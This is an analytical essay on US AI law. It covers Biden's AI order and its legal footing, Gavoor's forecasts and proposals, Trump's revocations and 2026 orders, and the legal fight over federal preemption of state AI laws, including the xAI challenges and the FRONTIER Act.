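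Under *Loper Bright*, the judges would then have to decide for themselves what those words allow. The developer would argue that quarterly reports with no end date are supervision, not a study, and that a model's ability to replicate itself has little to do with industrial capacity. BIS had already argued that military equipment increasingly contains AI, so the government needs to know which companies can supply advanced models, whether the models are reliable and how well they withstand cyberattacks. The statute's wording also helps BIS, because the Court in *Loper Bright* mentioned "appropriate" as a word that can leave an agency some flexibility. BIS would probably win on most of the rule. The questions about biological weapons are the rule's weakest part, because BIS had to argue that the defense industry must prepare for enemies who misuse AI.

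The developer would next argue that this is a major question. AI is important, and nobody had used the DPA to monitor its development like this before. But BIS has long conducted mandatory surveys of defense-related industries, and the rule would have let companies train and sell whatever they liked. The student-loan plan was on a very different scale, since it would have cancelled hundreds of billions of dollars of debt. Even if the judges thought the question was major, the statute's phrase "require such reports" is fairly clear authorization for the rule.

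Drawing on Gavoor's own specialty, a developer could also argue, as in the census case, that BIS's stated reason was not the real one and that it had presented a safety policy as a defense study. This would be harder to prove here, because Biden openly gave both reasons in the order.

A licensing rule that required companies to get BIS's approval before releasing a model would almost certainly have failed, because BIS would have been claiming control over a whole industry under a provision for collecting information. Gavoor's warning about "new and bold" uses fits such a rule much better than it fits the duty Biden imposed.

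If a company advertised its AI tax adviser as being as accurate as an accountant without ever having checked, the FTC could sue under its power to stop "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. *Loper Bright* would not be an obstacle, because false advertising is a core example of a deceptive practice, whether or not the product contains AI. The major questions doctrine would have little bearing, because the FTC would be using a familiar power against one company's claims.

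The FTC brought a similar case in September 2024 against DoNotPay, which had promoted its service as a "robot lawyer". Even the International Center for Law & Economics, which wants lighter AI regulation, would let the FTC keep policing demonstrated harms. The commission's legal authority would be much weaker if it used the same statute to run an industry, for example by declaring it "unfair" to release any powerful model without government-approved tests.

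Gavoor himself brought up *Loper Bright* in October 2024. He wondered whether the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up within NIST to evaluate advanced models, was a regulatory agency without a statute authorizing it, and he listed the ruling among several decisions that showed judges' skepticism toward such bodies. The ruling is an odd fit because the institute tested models by agreement with their developers and claimed no statutory power over them for a court to interpret. He made a stronger point when he added that a body without a statute could disappear on a new president's first day.

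### What Gavoor wanted from Congress

Gavoor set out his alternative in The Hill five months before Biden signed the order. He rejected pure laissez-faire because the market alone would not solve the social problems that AI might cause. He was almost as doubtful about a powerful new regulator. He discussed two Senate hearings, one of which had shown support for such an agency. At the other, Stanford law professor Daniel Ho testified that the government lagged severely behind industry in AI expertise. Gavoor asked how an agency could regulate a technology that the government did not yet know how to use responsibly.

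Gavoor argued that Congress should not give the agency permanent authority, because it would be delegating to experts "who simply do not exist right now". Congress should instead make the agency report regularly and seek reauthorization, and should itself keep passing narrow, "soft-touch" laws rather than one broad statute. He preferred a new agency to a stronger FTC because he thought strengthening the FTC would make the subject more partisan. In the op-ed he called for "biannual" reauthorization, which strictly means twice a year, but in 2024 he gave the interval as two years. By 2024 he also described the agency as almost advisory, with "relatively weak powers", whereas in the op-ed it would oversee and enforce.

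The legal case for narrow statutes is good. Seanhenry VanDyke, the third panelist at the 2023 event, warned that if Congress lists only the AI risks it knows about, the major questions doctrine may stop an agency from dealing with new ones, but if Congress tells the agency to handle whatever comes up, courts may one day find that it has given away its power to make laws. Congress would avoid both problems if it kept returning to the subject. Thierer, who disagrees with Gavoor about the market, also wanted separate bills on subjects such as privacy and driverless cars, and called one giant bill a recipe for failure.

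But Gavoor's plan depends on Congress returning to AI repeatedly, and he concedes in the same op-ed that Congress "tends to regulate infrequently on the same subject". VanDyke's example was the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which Congress had little will to revisit when new problems appeared online. The lease makes this worse because the agency would close if Congress did nothing, so its opponents would only have to stall.

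Regular renewal doesn't guarantee modest powers. The Defense Production Act comes up for renewal every few years, and Rinehart notes that Congress has used those occasions to expand the president's powers under it.

As a sturdier arrangement, the New Lines Institute (2024) proposed an AI agency with explicit but flexible authority and a law that would partly restore *Chevron*. At the oral argument in *Relentless*, the companion case to *Loper Bright*, Justice Kagan imagined an AI statute with "all kinds of delegations" to agencies, according to WatersTechnology's *Chevron's absence leaves questions for elusive AI regulation in US*. Congress can still pass such a statute if it delegates explicitly. Gavoor's objection to a permanent grant of authority is mainly practical, and it weakens as the government hires the experts he said it lacked.

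Congress has since passed at least one law of the kind Gavoor wanted. In 2024 he cited nonconsensual deepfake pornography as a use that clearly needed guardrails. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish such images and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC, whose powers Gavoor had not wanted to increase, enforces the removal rule.

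Without a new statute, regulation falls to the agencies and states that already have authority. The FTC can pursue deception, and civil-rights agencies can pursue discrimination. Safety regulators can recall products, as the federal road-safety agency had already done with Tesla's self-driving software by the time of Gavoor's panel. States can act under their own laws. Most of these tools work best after someone has been hurt or misled, so they are a poor substitute for checking a model that might help someone build a biological weapon before it causes harm. Biden's order got the government information about such models, but the federal government would very probably need a new statute to stop a company from releasing one.

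## What revoking an AI order changes, and whether a president can displace state AI laws

Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Agencies no longer had to follow Biden's instructions, and an agency that had not started a required report could drop it. But agencies had been carrying out the order for more than a year, and the revocation did not automatically undo what they had done.

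### What survives a revocation

A finished regulation is the hardest thing to undo because a statute gives it legal force. If BIS had completed its reporting rule for large AI models, developers would have had to keep filing reports under Trump until the bureau formally suspended or repealed it. But BIS had only proposed the rule, so it bound nobody and the bureau could leave it unfinished.

Guidance is easier to replace, but it doesn't necessarily lapse when a president revokes the order behind it. M-24-10, OMB's memo on agencies' own use of AI, rested on two statutes as well as the order, and it stayed in place until OMB replaced it. On immigration, the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA) told its members it was unclear whether the government would withdraw certain policies on visas for highly skilled people and on temporary entry for entrepreneurs. The visa statutes had not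 changed, but officials could change how generously they applied them.

Revoking Order 14110 took away much of the AI Safety Institute's political support but did not abolish it. The order had not explicitly called for the institute, as Frazier pointed out when he interviewed Gavoor that January, and an office usually lasts until someone with authority over it closes it.

On January 23, Trump's Order 14179, reproduced on the legal reference site CustomsMobile, addressed the agency actions left over from Biden's order. Section 5 told three White House advisers to review all of those actions and identify any that might get in the way of American AI "dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the identified actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The option to propose left room for notice and comment before agencies changed final rules.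 While a repeal was pending, agencies were to grant every exemption that the existing rules allowed.

Section 5 also gave OMB 60 days to revise its two AI memos. That instruction would have made little sense if the memos had already lapsed when Biden's order was revoked. OMB missed the deadline by ten days.

### Gavoor's reading of the revocation

In the January 2025 interview with Frazier and colleagues, Gavoor said that people should read the revocation together with two other changes. Trump was also undoing Biden's orders on racial equity, including one that Order 14110 and OMB's guidance had drawn on, and he had frozen hiring and begun dismissing staff. Gavoor thought the three together would remove Biden's AI policy "root and stem".

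An office can keep its legal status and still lose the people who do its work. Gavoor mentioned a government memo reminding agencies that they could more easily dismiss employees who had served less than one or two years. An office as new as the AI Safety Institute was especially vulnerable to such dismissals.

He also argued that Trump was "returning to the baseline that he had at the end of his first term", meaning Order 13960, which Biden had kept, built on and then "shunted in a different direction". This fairly describes policy on the government's own AI. It explains much less of the rest of Trump's second-term AI policy, because Order 13960 did not cover private developers' most advanced models or state laws, and Trump later issued orders on both.

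Gavoor called the earlier approach "the non-politicized version of AI", which seems to conflict with his 2021 concern about discrimination. He has not publicly reconciled the two, but his October 2024 interview with Frazier and colleagues suggests a way to do so. He described instructions to obey the Constitution and civil-rights laws as "tautological", since agencies already had to obey them, though he was glad to see constitutional protections written down. He called some other restrictions "policy calls", including a limit on using AI to infer a person's emotional state. On this view, preventing illegal discrimination is ordinary legal compliance, and AI policy becomes political when a president uses it to pursue something more.

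The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't fully justify the phrase. An agency may not know that its system discriminates until it tests for this, and the law often doesn't specify how much testing to do. The anti-bias standards that Gavoor wanted in 2021 would themselves have been policy choices. People also disagree about what existing law requires, as the dispute over disparate impact shows. Gavoor was also inconsistent about "other social ends". He objected to using AI policy to promote clean energy, but listed energy independence among the benefits of Trump's approach.

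### Biden's national security memorandum

Order 14110 had also required a national security memorandum on AI, which Biden issued in October 2024. The memorandum directed defense and intelligence agencies on how to adopt and protect AI, and came with a separate framework of restrictions that officials could update more easily. Gavoor noted that the memorandum pushed agencies toward the most advanced commercial models much harder than M-24-10 did. He said the government had funded or developed earlier military technologies such as nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft, but companies had taken the lead on AI.

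Gavoor thought this would change how the military buys things. A guided missile might keep the same hardware for years but need new software every month to stay ahead of an enemy's jamming. He considered faster procurement the "sleeper" in the memorandum. He also saw a drawback, because the slow procedures exist partly to protect competition and make lock-in less likely.

In October Gavoor expected much of the memorandum's policy to survive a change of president, with the civil-rights provisions most at risk. He argued that the policy would become more durable the longer agencies and companies organized their work around it. By January he presumed that the revocation of Order 14110 had also ended the memorandum.

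That presumption was too quick. A national security memorandum is a separate presidential directive, and revoking the order that asked for it does not clearly cancel it. The order that revoked Order 14110 also directed the national security adviser to review Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind, which implies they were still in force. It is unclear whether Trump later withdrew the AI memorandum, so the forecast remains unsettled. Gavoor's earlier distinction between the document and the practices it encourages holds up better.

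### How his other forecasts turned out

Gavoor had "a very high level of certainty" that Trump would issue AI orders of his own. This was a safe prediction, because the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order and replace it with a different approach. Trump signed Order 14179 the day before *Lawfare* published the interview.

His forecast about Order 14141 is harder to interpret. Biden signed that order on January 14, 2025, to speed up the building of AI data centers and clean power for them. Gavoor first guessed that Trump would revoke it, then said he would be "unsurprised if 14141 was not completely rescinded". He may have predicted revocation both times, even though the second remark looks like a reversal, because he seems to use double negatives for emphasis. At the end of the interview he said he would be "unsurprised if we didn't find ourselves talking about this" again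 soon, plainly meaning that they would.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI infrastructure on July 23, 2025, in Order 14318. The new order still offered data centers federal land and faster permits, but it also covered gas and coal plants to power them. As Gavoor had expected, some of Biden's ideas returned in a form that suited Trump's energy policy.

The same habit makes his view of chief AI officers ambiguous. According to the transcript, which *Lawfare* generated automatically and warns may contain errors, he would be "utterly unsurprised" if the general idea of such an officer "does not remain intact". Taken literally, this means he expected the posts to go. But he then suggested that the officers might also take on work for DOGE, which implies that they would stay. OMB kept the posts in M-25-21, so his prediction was right only if he meant that they would stay.

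Gavoor said he was unsure what would happen to the AI Safety Institute, but guessed that Trump would either shrink and change it or abolish it. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission centered on national security and competitiveness. Gavoor had correctly described how the institute might survive, although his guess covered most of the possible outcomes.

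### Voluntary review in 2026

Trump moved further from his 2020 policy on June 2, 2026, when he signed an order on the most advanced models. He asked developers to let the government assess a model for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech*, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary. A president needs no statute to ask a company for something, so a voluntary framework avoids the legal problem that a compulsory review would face.

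Critics disagreed about whether that was a strength. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order had the basic structure of a good regulatory system but should have made it mandatory. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking and the courts.

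Heath's concern is more serious if companies cannot comfortably refuse a government request. A developer that sells to the government, or needs its permission to export, may treat a request as an order. Yet there may be no rule for the public to comment on and no formal decision to challenge in court. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, had described an unpublished federal framework as a de facto licensing system for AI models, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

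On September 29 the White House announced another order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented them as evidence that the administration would rather work with the industry than regulate it.

Gavoor is not known to have commented on the June order or the September accord. He discusses AI policy in Trump's second term in an undated podcast for the Federalist Society, but the published description does not include his opinions. His phrase for Biden's policy, "executive order based regulation", would describe the 2026 arrangements at least as well.

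### Why an executive order cannot displace state law

In January 2025 Gavoor expected a "potentially agonistic relationship", meaning a continuing contest, between federal AI policy and some states. He thought former Biden officials would take their ideas to Democratic states and develop them with think tanks there. He also expected states such as California to become slightly friendlier to business to avoid losing investment to Texas. He did not say whether federal law should override the states, and he has made no known public comment on the question since.

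The contest has happened, but not quite as he described. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but Republicans have also defended state regulation. It isn't clear how much former Biden officials were involved.

The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, so federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also find preemption when nobody could obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. An agency's regulation can also preempt state law if a statute gives the agency enough power. An executive order that merely announces a national policy cannot, because the president cannot enact a statute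 alone.

Trump's allies therefore tried Congress first. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig (2025). Supporters then failed to add a moratorium to the annual defense bill, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026).

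On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to discourage state AI laws. The law firm Baker Botts points out that the order did not itself preempt or invalidate any of them. IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* adds that the order gave the Justice Department no new powers and did not make state laws easier to challenge.

### The tools in the December 2025 order

Trump told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It began in January 2026. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), published that November, describes a separate task force on criminal and civil misuse of AI. The Litigation Task Force could argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce, but it is hard to win that argument by showing only that a law affects companies in other states.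 In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to California's restrictions on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork came from other states.

The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. It had still not done so that spring, according to the law firm Jenner & Block (2026). Such a list could guide the task force and frighten legislators, but listing a state law would not affect its validity.

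States whose AI laws conflict with the policy could also lose federal money. The order threatened the broadband grant money they had left after paying to build networks, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reported that agencies would consider similar conditions on other grants. This may be the strongest threat in practice, since a state can lose money long before a court decides whether the condition was legal. But an agency needs authority from Congress to impose a condition, and a state must be able to understand the condition when it accepts the grant.

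The order also assigned tasks to two independent agencies. One of them, the Federal Communications Commission, was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, according to DC Journal. A valid regulation could preempt state law, but the commission would have to find authority over AI developers in statutes about communications, and the major questions doctrine would be a serious obstacle.

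The FTC had to explain how its ban on deception might override state laws that make AI systems alter truthful answers. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement says that federal law implicitly overrides measures such as Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict with federal regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC had no power to preempt state law.

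A policy statement does not bind the public, and after *Loper Bright* a court would decide for itself what the FTC's statute means. The theory also has a practical weakness. If a bank adjusts a lending model to reduce a disparity and discloses the change, it is hard to see which customer it has deceived.

### What has happened in court

Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the only state law named in Trump's order. The act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later.

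The Justice Department (2026) relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It argued that Colorado was making companies discriminate by requiring them to prevent unintentional disparities, and that the state was allowing discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument did not depend on Trump's December order, so the government could have made it even if he had never signed the order.

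No court decided whether it was correct. Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking to suspend the case deadlines while legislators reconsidered the law, and a magistrate judge paused enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The FTC's July proposal therefore targeted a law Colorado had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

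The administration fared worse in Minnesota, where it backed xAI's challenge to a law against tools that make fake nude images of real people. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continues. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes his finding that the state had acted "democratically and nearly unanimously" to protect the public from an undisputed harm.

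Federal pressure can work without a court victory. In Utah, the White House called a Republican legislator's AI safety bill unfixable, and he withdrew it, though he plans to bring it back. But six months after Trump signed the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### One national rule or many

Only Congress can clearly settle the matter. On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a narrower framework that would preempt some state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

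Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. States could still protect children, set rules for businesses that use AI and enforce their general laws. The bill had not passed by late November, and Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

At a December 2026 panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued for one national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect to do it, he said. States may also define AI products differently. Large companies can pay lawyers to sort this out, but smaller ones may stop offering a service in some states.

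Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who withdrew his bill, replied that states had acted because Congress had not. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He opposed even a three-year freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A time limit on the freeze would at least pressure Congress to return to the subject, as Gavoor wanted in 2023, and states would regain their powers if Congress didn't act.

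Fiefia's division of labor is sensible. A developer usually trains a model once and releases it nationwide, so fifty different testing rules could be wasteful. Hiring, lending and fraud are different because states regulated them long before AI. The case for uniformity is also much weaker when there is no federal standard to replace the state laws. In September, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI development* (2026) that 26 attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress for a comprehensive federal standard.

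Trahan now wants the FRONTIER Act to set a floor, like the federal minimum wage, that states could exceed but not go below. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, similarly wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. A floor would leave states free to respond to new risks, but it would not give Schruers the single standard he wants, since a national company would still have to meet the strictest state's rules. A floor could also be hard to apply. If federal law required a thorough audit every two years and a state required a simpler one every six months, a court might have to decide which was more protective.
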